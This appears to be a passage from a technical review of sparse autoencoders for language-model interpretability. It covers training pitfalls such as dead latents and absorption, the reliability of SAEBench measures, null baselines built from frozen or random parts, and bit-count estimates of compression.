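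The auxiliary loss doesn't always prevent dead latents. On a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents still had 91.7% dead, while a BatchTopK SAE of the same size had none. Naihin and Stambler attribute many of these dead latents to encoder rows of unequal length. A long row produces high scores on most tokens, so the same few latents keep ranking in the top k.

Their alternative is to change the score itself. An ordinary score grows with the length of the activation and the length of the encoder row. Theirs depends on the angle between the two, plus a learned share of the activation's length:

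score = e^b × ‖x‖^a × cos(x, w) + offset

The activation's length has no effect when a = 0 and its full effect when a = 1. On Gemma-2-2B, this score left at most 0.1% of latents dead without any auxiliary loss, and explained variance was 4 to 7 points higher than with the ordinary score. On the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, however, 72% of latents still died without the loss, compared with 83% with the ordinary score. Training took 8% to 10% longer.

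### Splitting, absorption and hedging

An SAE with no dead latents can still have latents that don't match the host model's features. Suppose the host model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), and half of the texts about animals are about dogs. A text about a cat then gives (1, 0), and a text about a dog gives (1, 1).

An SAE with one latent for each feature needs one active latent for cats and two for dogs, so its average L0 is 1.5. An SAE with latents along (1, 0) and (1, 1) reconstructs both texts equally well with an L0 of 1, so pressure for sparsity favours it. Its "animal" latent is off for texts about dogs because the dog latent includes the animal direction. This is called absorption. A user who searched for texts about animals with the "animal" latent would miss half of them.

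Hedging happens when the dictionary is too narrow. If the SAE has only one latent, pointing it exactly at "animal" leaves an average squared error of 0.5. The error falls to 0.19 if the latent points about 32 degrees away from "animal", towards "dog". The latent then mixes the two features because they often occur together.

Latents tend to split as the dictionary gets wider. In a small SAE, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A wider SAE had three: one mostly for digits, one mostly for letters, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The extra detail can be useful, but someone looking for the base64 latent has to find all three.

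An L0 that is too low or too high causes problems. With two latents and k = 1, the dog example must end in absorption because only one latent can be active on a dog. With k = 2, both pairs of latents described above reconstruct the input perfectly, so minimizing the loss does not favor the pair that matches the features.

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption with a nested loss. The SAE must reconstruct the activation several times, each time using only its first m latents:

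loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂₍ₘ₎‖²

The sum runs over a few widths, which are additional settings to choose. In the dog example, with m = 1 and m = 2, the first latent has to reconstruct dogs by itself, so it can't stay off when a dog appears. But using a single latent for two features also produces hedging, so the first latent tilts towards "dog". McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs this way and found that the early latents were active much more often than the later ones, as expected of general features. They still list as an open problem whether Matryoshka training resolves splitting.

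### Losses that involve the host model

Reconstruction error treats every part of the activation alike, including parts that hardly affect the host model's output. End-to-end fine-tuning addresses this by splicing the reconstruction into the host model and comparing its next-token probabilities with the original ones. The KL divergence measures the difference. McDougall and colleagues use

loss = (MSE + αβ × KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE/KL

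MSE is the reconstruction error, and β sets how much the output counts relative to it. Training treats α as a constant when computing gradients, so α only puts the two terms on the same scale. The loss therefore always has the same value as the MSE, whatever happens to the KL divergence, so the KL divergence must be logged separately. Each step also runs the later layers on the reconstruction and passes gradients back through them. McDougall and colleagues apply the method only to a few finished SAEs, for a short final phase.

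A built-in SAE goes further, because the host model trains along with it. A general form of the joint objective is

loss = task loss + α‖x − x̂‖² + β × S(z)

where S(z) measures how active the code is. For an offline SAE, x is fixed data. Here the host model's own weights produce x, so the added terms also change the host. It can lower the reconstruction term without any better code, simply by making its activations smaller. Halving x cuts the squared error to a quarter, and the next layer can double its weights to compensate. Dividing the error by the variance of x closes this shortcut.

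The sparsity term can make the host model less capable. Suppose S counts active latents, β is 0.01, and 20 of the latents active on each token improve the task loss by only 0.005 each. Dropping them raises the task loss by 0.1 but lowers the penalty by 0.2, so the joint loss improves even though the model gets worse at its task. If α and β are very small, the task loss dominates, and nothing prevents latents from having the mixed meanings that led Bricken and colleagues to abandon the built-in approach. TopK designs such as Takahashi and colleagues' have neither weight, but their users must choose k, which limits the host model in a similar way.

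Accuracy doesn't have to fall when a model uses a sparse code. The maths-solving model in *Beyond Dense States* had almost the same accuracy as CoLaR, a rival without a sparse code. But the two methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. That would require training the same model with and without the sparse part.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, presented in 2025, make the host model itself sparse instead. Training forces most of the weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others, and researchers can trace small circuits through the model. The approach has no second network and no reconstruction error. At a given size, though, sparser weights make the model less capable as well as easier to interpret. OpenAI's researchers also found it hard to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Like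 a built-in SAE, the approach doesn't help with a model that already exists.

### Settings for one SAE, and the cost of sweeps

Gemma Scope 2 shows how many choices go into a single JumpReLU SAE, in addition to the host layer and the site within it.

| Setting | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|
| Dictionary width | about 16,000, 65,000, 262,000 or 1 million |
| Target L0 | 10, 50, 100 or 150 |
| Sparsity weight | rises from 0 to λ over the first 50,000 steps |
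| Bandwidth ε | 0.001 |
| Initial thresholds | 0.001 |
| Learning rate | 0.00007, after a rise from a tenth of that over 1,000 steps |
| Optimiser | Adam, with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.999 |
| Batch size | 4,096 activations |
| Scale of activations | average squared length of 1 |
| Initial weights | random decoder directions of length 1; encoder starts as the decoder's transpose |

Rescaling the activations saves some tuning. Their raw size can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so without rescaling, the same λ would have a different effect at each layer. With rescaling, McDougall and colleagues could use the same learning rate and bandwidth for every run.

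Width and L0 have no single right value, so the collection includes a range of both. At each of four selected layers in a Gemma 3 model, it has residual-stream SAEs in four widths, and attention and MLP SAEs in three widths each, all at three values of L0. That makes 12 + 9 + 9 = 30 SAEs per layer, or 120 in total, not counting any repeat runs with different random seeds.

Comparing designs multiplies the number of SAEs to train again. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs: five architectures at six levels of sparsity for each of three host models. They used one layer per model and a single width. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 GPU-hours to train a somewhat larger SAE. At that rate, the 90 SAEs would take 1,080 GPU-hours. Repeating the comparison at three widths, with three random seeds for each, would take 810 SAEs and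 9,720 GPU-hours.

A new loss term needs a sweep of its own, and the result can depend heavily on its weight. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, wanted to break up latents that blend several meanings. He trained a second, smaller SAE to reconstruct the first one's decoder directions, and penalised each direction that it could reconstruct easily:

penalty = λ₂ × average of exp(−‖d − d̂‖²/σ²)

Here d is a decoder direction and d̂ is its reconstruction. Levinson tried three values of λ₂ and three of σ² on GPT-2 Large. The best combination, λ₂ = 0.3 and σ² = 1, reduced the tendency of latents to be active together by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, but it also raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. One latent, for the word "too", split into a latent for "excessively" and another for "also". With λ₂ = 1, latents were active together more often than with no penalty,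 and reconstruction error rose by 13% to 20%. A control run with λ₂ = 0 showed no systematic change, so the effects come from the penalty and not from training two SAEs together.

Some sweeps are avoidable. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, use a nested loss to cover many values of k in one run:

loss = average over j of ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖², for j from 1 to k

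where x̂ⱼ uses only the j most active latents. This differs from a Matryoshka loss, which nests by width. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a single SAE trained up to k = 128 matched or beat separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 32, 64 and 128. A training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for an equally optimised TopK SAE. One run therefore did the work of three for about 1% more time per step, although Balagansky and colleagues tested only this one host model.

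### What to log during training

L0 shows whether the sparsity control is working, but not whether the target is right. When Naihin and Stambler tried to train JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 near 80 on 50 million tokens, L0 rose within a few hundred steps and stayed in the thousands, even when they varied the penalty's weight more than thirtyfold. They concluded that the method needs a longer training schedule. Because L0 is an average, it also hides differences between tokens. An L0 of 100 could mean 20 active latents on half of the tokens and 180 on the rest.

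The share of dead latents shows how much of an SAE's width is wasted, but it depends on how many tokens are checked. A latent that activates once in 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of staying inactive for any given 10 million, so a short window can count rare but working latents as dead. A latent can also be active without being useful. In one of Naihin and Stambler's ordinary SAEs for Qwen3-8B, over 98% of the 65,536 latents were alive. About 56,000 of them had no close match in the SAE with angle-based scores, and 86% of those latents' activity fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors. Qwen3-8B rescales each vector to a standard length before passing it to a sublayer, so these latents mostly track length, which the model largely discards.

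Firing frequencies, the share of tokens on which each latent is active, give a fuller picture than either number because they reveal both latents that are active almost everywhere and latents that are close to dead. McDougall and colleagues computed them over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that less frequent latents tend to be slightly easier to interpret. This check can miss absorption. In the dog example, the absorbed "animal" latent is active on half of the animal texts, which looks normal unless one already knows that the latent should be active on all of them.

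Explained variance shows whether the reconstruction is improving, but gives little information about which latents the SAE has learned. Naihin and Stambler's ordinary and angle-based SAEs for Qwen3-8B both had an explained variance of 0.77. But the single best latent for each labelled concept classified texts with 66.7% accuracy in the ordinary SAE and 81.3% in the angle-based one.

An overall figure can also look good when reconstruction fails on particular tokens. Naihin and Stambler report that, for the longest quarter of activations, the ordinary SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. This is hard to reconcile with an overall explained variance of 0.77. A reconstruction that long has a squared error of at least 8.5², or about 72, times the activation's squared length, and errors of that size on a quarter of the tokens would make the overall explained variance −17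 or lower. The two numbers probably rest on different samples or definitions, so the size of the failure is uncertain. In a new training run, logging explained variance separately for short and long activations would show whether the problem occurs, and it adds almost no computation.

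## What a fair test of benefit requires

The claim that an SAE earns its cost rests on five premises:

1. The task matters to someone.
2. The SAE does the task better than the strongest cheaper method, given equal data and equal tuning.
3. The difference is larger than the measurement noise.
4. A trained SAE does better than a null one, in which some or all of the weights are random.
5. Over all its uses, the gain exceeds the total cost.

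People seldom need an SAE to tell French text from German, but they use tasks like this as stand-ins for ones that are harder to score, such as finding out why a model misbehaves. A high score on a stand-in is evidence of benefit only if SAEs that do well on it also do well on the real task. The most widely used set of SAE tests, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), contains both kinds of task. *SAEBench* presents most of its tasks as relevant to practical problems but describes some as diagnostic.

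Equal tuning is easy to get wrong. If a researcher trains 30 SAEs and reports the best one, the method it is compared with should also get 30 attempts. Choosing among latents gives the SAE many more attempts. Suppose a researcher searches 16,384 latents for the one that best matches the labels on 20 texts. If each latent were on or off at random with equal probability, about three would still match at least 18 of the 20 labels. The final score must therefore come from texts that were not used to choose the latent. "Equal data" here means equal labelled data. The unlabelled text used to train the SAE should be counted among the resources it requires.

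For someone who only wants a task done, the null SAE is another alternative that takes little compute. If its random latents work as well as trained ones, training is unnecessary. Anyone who claims that trained latents reveal what a model has learned must show that they beat the null SAE, because random latents can't reveal that.

### The break-even rule

Let F be the one-off cost of the SAE, c the cost of each use, g the gain from each use and N the number of uses, all measured relative to the strongest cheaper method. The SAE earns its cost when

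N × (g − c) > F

If g is larger than c, this means N > F/(g − c). If g is not larger than c and F is positive, no number of uses is enough.

Here is an example with invented prices. A team regularly investigates why its model gives bad answers, and an SAE saves an engineer an hour per investigation, worth $100. Running the SAE and checking its labels costs an extra $20 each time. The team trains ten SAEs to find a good one. Each takes 12 GPU-hours, about what Korznikov and colleagues needed, so at $3 per GPU-hour, training costs $360. Labels cost another $40, and an engineer spends 80 hours on the set-up, which costs $8,000. F is therefore $8,400.

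| Illustrative case | F | g | c | Investigations needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE saves an hour | $8,400 | $100 | $20 | 105 |
| SAE saves half an hour | $8,400 | $50 | $20 | 280 |
| Free ready-made SAE, 20 hours of set-up | $2,000 | $100 | $20 | 25 |
| SAE saves ten minutes | $8,400 | $17 | $20 | never |

Training makes up only 4% of the one-off cost in this example, and the engineer's time makes up nearly all the rest. Halving the gain g almost triples the number of investigations needed, so a small error in measuring the benefit can reverse the decision.

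The cost per use can also be negative. A linear probe needs new labelled examples for every new property, while an SAE may already have a suitable latent. If using that latent saves $50 per property and the SAE is as accurate as the probe, then g = 0 and c = −$50, and the SAE breaks even after 168 properties. An SAE can therefore earn its cost without being more accurate than other methods if it has many uses.

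### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly to compare them with one another, and scored them on eight measures. Five of these measures come up repeatedly in arguments about whether SAEs work.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents capture a known concept. For each concept, such as positive sentiment, the test picks the k latents whose average activity differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it. It then trains a linear probe on those latents alone, and the score is the probe's accuracy on new texts. With k = 1, a high score means a single latent tracks the concept.

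Automated interpretation tests whether a latent has a describable meaning. A language model uses only the latent's label to predict whether each new passage activates the latent, and the score is the fraction of predictions that are correct.

RAVEL tests whether someone can use the latents to change one fact without changing others. The researcher encodes the words "Paris" and "Tokyo", then trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. After the edit, the host model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the isolation score measures how often the others stay the same. RAVEL's overall score is the average of the two.

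Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. Suppose that every doctor in the training texts is a man and every nurse is a woman. A probe trained to tell doctors from nurses may then rely on gender. The test sets to zero the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much the probe improves on texts where gender and profession are unrelated:

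SCR = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − biased accuracy)

If the biased probe scores 65%, an unbiased one scores 95%, and removal raises the biased probe's score to 77%, SCR is (77 − 65)/(95 − 65), or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) applies a similar idea to several classes at once. With four professions, for example, the test trains a probe for each one, then zeroes the N latents that matter most to that probe. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the other three. If the nurse probe loses 12 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, the score for nurses is 0.10.

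These measures often give conflicting results. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but at the usual levels of sparsity they did best on five of the eight measures. Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining the measures into a single score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

SAEBench was also not designed to show that SAEs outperform methods that need less compute. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods do better on several of the tasks. In sparse probing, all their SAEs clearly beat a probe that used the same number of individual activation entries, which scored 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. But a probe that uses the whole activation is a much stronger baseline.

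### The audit of May 2026

David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). He covered the five above and sae-probes. This newer version of sparse probing uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes each probe by cross-validation, which means testing each setting on examples held back from training.

His first test measured noise. He ran each measure five times on the same finished SAE, an SAE from Gemma Scope with about 65,000 latents, and changed only the random seed. Any variation in the scores was therefore noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest difference between two SAEs that one can trust at the 95% level, with one run for each, is

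minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution and allows for the uncertainty in estimating s from only five runs.

| Measure | Average score | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
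| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

With TPP at 50 latents, one SAE has to score nearly twice as high as another before a single run of each can distinguish them. RAVEL's overall score varies far less from run to run than its cause score, apparently because the cause and isolation scores move in opposite directions and averaging them cancels out the changes.

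Averaging several runs lowers these thresholds. By Chanin's formula, the threshold is about 2.3s with three runs per SAE and about 1.5s with five. (He gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula.) The thresholds cover only the noise in the evaluation, not the further variation from retraining the same SAE design with a new seed.

For the second test, Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at regular intervals. With 50 or more latents removed, both SCR and TPP got worse during training for all four SAEs. At the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. If these scores were accurate, training would make an SAE worse. Chanin concludes that the measures are at fault. This assumes that longer training improves an SAE, and the steady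 fall in reconstruction error is only partial evidence for that.

He then trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, with three seeds for each. This is closer to the comparisons researchers usually make. If each number of latents counts as a separate measure, only 7 of 34 measures reliably separated the four versions: the four reconstruction measures, sae-probes with one and five latents, and RAVEL's overall score. On several others, including SCR with 10 latents and ordinary sparse probing with one latent, each of the three seeds gave a different winner, so a researcher who trained each version once would have picked a winner largely by chance.

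The third test compared the measures with a known right answer, using artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, which Chanin developed with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 true features, each a random direction, and every activation is a sum of a few of them plus a fixed offset. Most of the features belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. Some features are active far more often than others, as in real text.

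Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on these activations. To score how well an SAE had learned the true directions, he paired each latent with a different true feature and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. He then used a rank correlation to check whether SAEs with better directions also got higher benchmark scores. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree and −1 when one reverses the other.

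| Measure | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features, 1 / 4 / 16 latents | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
| TPP, 10 / 100 / 500 latents removed | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| SCR, 10 / 100 / 500 latents removed | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents, although it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. TPP scores at the standard setting of 10 latents had no relation to SAE quality. Sparse probing did well overall, but it couldn't separate good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on features within its range, while the similarity of their directions to the true features' directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't run this test on automated interpretation or RAVEL, which need real text and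 a real language model.

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six measures. In one of SAEBench's main results, Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs beat other designs by 30% to 40% on SCR and feature absorption. The SCR half of that claim is now doubtful, but Chanin did not audit the absorption measure.

### Can SAEs find features when the answer is known?

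Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test, but they tested the SAEs instead of the measures. They placed 3,200 true features in a space of 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Then they trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the true number of features and the average number active. For each true feature, they looked for the latent with the most similar direction.

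In the more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times more frequent than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the TopK SAE recovered 43%.

Almost all the features the autoencoders recovered were among the most frequent, which helps explain how they can reconstruct their inputs well but recover features poorly. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%.

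Rarity is only part of the explanation. When every feature was equally frequent, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but the BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 out of 3,200 at a cosine similarity above 0.8, while explaining about 67% of the variance. TopK's success shows the problem was solvable. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because it fixes the number of active latents for every input, which leaves fewer other codes that training could settle on.

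One objection to this test is that its features are independent, unlike those in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues reply that SAEs that fail an easy test are unlikely to pass a harder one. They also tried SynthSAEBench, which has correlated features. TopK again came first, with an average similarity of 0.64 between each true feature and its closest latent, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. Using the benchmark's recommended settings, Chanin's SAEs reached 0.56 to 0.79. The two studies calculated similarity differently, which may explain part of the gap, but the poor recovery may also depend on how the SAEs were trained.

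### SAEs with frozen random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three partly random ones:

- In a frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In a frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder directions stay random, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
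- In a soft-frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

If the standard measures detect meaningful features, trained SAEs should clearly beat all three. Korznikov and colleagues report that, on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the frozen SAEs scored 0.87 for automated interpretation, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. The frozen SAEs scored 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing with RAVEL.

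These pairs make the null look stronger than any one frozen SAE was. The probing score comes from a frozen decoder and the editing score from a soft-frozen one. The detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 show that no frozen SAE matched the trained one on everything:

| | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
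| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also tested a later layer and a Llama model, with three seeds for each SAE. Trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, a difference that isn't significant may still be real. Overall, the frozen SAEs came surprisingly close to the trained ones but usually did worse.

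### How much freedom a frozen SAE keeps

The most serious objection is that these SAEs are less random than they sound. A frozen-decoder SAE for Gemma-2-2B still has about 170 million trained encoder weights, and sparse probing and automated interpretation depend only on the encoder. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder of a trained SAE, so that each latent wrote out some other latent's direction. He also built an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, and set its threshold to give the usual L0.

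| | Sparse probing | Sae-probes | Automated interpretation | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Everything random | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder left the first three scores unchanged, so a frozen decoder is a weak null for those measures. The frozen encoder is a better null, and it did worse, scoring 0.64 for probing against the trained SAE's 0.72. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for automated interpretation. These scores don't match those in Chanin's noise test because he used smaller versions of some tests here.

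The fully random SAE scored lower than the original on all six measures, though the drop in TPP is small compared with that measure's noise, so training does improve the scores. But random latents still scored about 0.74 on both probing measures, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because some of the thousands of random directions will partly line up with almost any concept. A probing score of 0.74 can therefore look like modest success even when the SAE has learned nothing.

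The 0.8 limit on the soft-frozen decoder is also looser than it sounds. A direction of length one can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still gain a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with a given feature. Training can raise that to about 0.6 while staying within the limit.

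Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that an arbitrary feature lies within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A soft-frozen latent therefore almost certainly can't match a given feature exactly, but the calculation doesn't rule out a partial match of 0.6, which may be enough for an edit to work.

They did test tighter limits. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, a direction can gain a perpendicular component of only about 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, which answers part of the objection. However, the encoder was free to learn throughout.

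To explain their results, Korznikov and colleagues suggest that much of an SAE's performance doesn't depend on finding new directions. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. They hypothesize that the encoder mainly learns to pick useful combinations from a large random dictionary.

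A defender of SAEs could also say that features belong to groups of latents, so tests of single latents can miss them. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and steer latents one at a time, and would gain little from an SAE whose latents had meaning only in groups. They also report that the best frozen SAEs trailed the trained ones by only 3% to 8% when the probe could use five latents. But on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the gap was wider with five latents (0.85 for trained, 0.80 for frozen) than with one (0.72 and 0.69), which gives the objection some support.

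### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another null baseline randomises the host model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

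For automated interpretation, a language model read each latent's description and judged whether highlighted tokens activated it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. The trained and random versions often had similar reconstruction scores too.

Heap and colleagues suggest that this result may arise because a random network can preserve structure already in the text. Suppose the inputs are sparse combinations of features, x = Dz, where z is the sparse code and the columns of D are the feature directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z, which has the same code z but new feature directions. An SAE can then find latents for particular words even though the network has learned nothing about them. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random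 networks make their inputs sparser.

They did find a measure that separated trained models from random ones. For each latent, they calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token t. A latent that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low, which means that most latents responded to one or a few tokens. High entropy isn't proof of abstraction, however, since the noise control had high entropy as well.

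The result does not hold equally well for all models. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. In an earlier study of models trained on chess games, SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in the trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts may not be rare in the way most language concepts are.

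### Weak measures or weak SAEs?

The results from these nulls could mean that the measures are too weak to detect a good SAE, or that the SAEs are poor. Researchers need better tests in the first case, and better SAEs or a different method in the second.

The case against the measures is stronger. SCR ranks a perfect SAE below imperfect ones, and automated interpretation gives the same score after someone shuffles the decoder. Heap and colleagues' SAEs may have described the random models correctly, but a high interpretability score couldn't show that a latent reflected anything the model had learned. Heap's and Korznikov's teams both say that their findings count against current evaluation methods, not against SAEs in general.

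Evidence against the SAEs has to come from cases where the right answer is known. In such cases, three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tried missed more than 90% of the features. This is a failure of the SAEs they trained, but the fourth design, TopK, did better, so the failure isn't common to every SAE.

It is still an open question whether TopK's advantage in finding features carries over to real models. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that it does, because frozen TopK SAEs also scored close to trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. But they had just shown that the measures behind those scores are weak. If the measures can't identify good features, the close scores don't show that TopK fails to find them.

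For new designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen SAEs on the same data, repeating the comparison with several seeds, and reporting the gap on each measure separately. At 12 GPU-hours per SAE, the frozen SAEs add 36 GPU-hours per seed. A team with a real task can learn more by running the frozen SAEs on that task. If the frozen SAEs do as well as the trained one, the team has no reason to credit the trained SAE's performance to the features it learned, however high it scores on a benchmark.

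## Compression and the information lost

Compression is the easiest claimed benefit of SAEs to check, because much of it is arithmetic. "Compression" can mean that a code has few active latents, takes few bits to store, or saves memory or time on real hardware. An SAE is designed to provide only the first. Its code for one of GPT-2 Small's 768-number activations may have 25,000 entries, so saving space requires storing only the active latents, each with an index and a value.

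### Counting the bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone who has the decoder. It takes log₂ m bits to say which of m latents is active and B bits to give its value, so each token needs at most about

description length = L0 × (B + log₂ m)

Their example is an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. They allow 7 bits per value, because latents are never negative and an 8-bit value can drop its sign bit. The index that identifies each active latent takes another 14.6 bits, so the code takes 65 × 21.6 ≈ 1,405 bits, two-thirds of them for indices. Sending the activation itself at 7 bits per number takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits, nearly four times as many.

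The formula gives an upper limit. For example, the order of the 65 latents carries no information, so a code can leave it out and save about 302 bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the sparsest possible dictionary, with one latent for every 128-token text that GPT-2 could read. Only one latent is active for any text, but its index takes 1,999 bits. They give the total as 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999, but their own formula adds 7 and 1,999, for a total of 2,006. The ordinary SAE still needs fewer bits than that, but by a much smaller margin.

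The comparison with the dense activation has a bigger problem, which Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge: the SAE's reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance. A dense code allowed the same error could also use fewer bits. For numbers with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the theoretical minimum is

bits per number = ½ log₂(1/d)

where d is the share of the variance lost. With d = 0.07, this gives 1.92 bits per number, or 1,473 bits per token. The Gaussian is the hardest case for a given variance, so an ideal dense code would never need more than this, and it would need less if the entries were correlated.

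No practical method quite reaches that limit. A simple quantiser, which rounds each number to one of a few levels, explains about 88% of the variance of Gaussian data at 2 bits per number and 97% at 3 bits. These rates equal 1,536 and 2,304 bits per token for GPT-2 Small. Most of the SAE's fourfold reduction therefore comes from allowing some error, which a quantiser can also do.

A sparse code can take more bits than a simple dense one. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on a transformer that decodes recordings from the visual cortex of mice. The activations have 64 numbers, and the SAE has 192 latents, of which up to 20 are active. With 20 active latents at 7 bits per value, the formula gives 292 bits. The reconstruction explained 88.5% of the variance. A 2-bit quantiser would explain about as much on Gaussian data, using 128 bits for the 64 numbers.

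### Repaying the decoder

The receiver can't use the code without the decoder, so its size counts too. The decoder for GPT-2 Small has 768 × 25,000 = 19.2 million numbers. At 8 bits each, that is 153.6 million bits. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token over 7-bit activations, so it repays the decoder after about 39,000 tokens. Against stronger alternatives, it takes much longer:

| Dense alternative | Bits per token | Tokens to repay an 8-bit decoder | Tokens to repay a 32-bit decoder |
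|---|---|---|---|
| 7 bits per number | 5,376 | 39,000 | 155,000 |
| 3-bit quantiser | 2,304 | 171,000 | 683,000 |
| Ideal code with the SAE's error | at most 1,473 | at least 2.2 million | at least 9 million |

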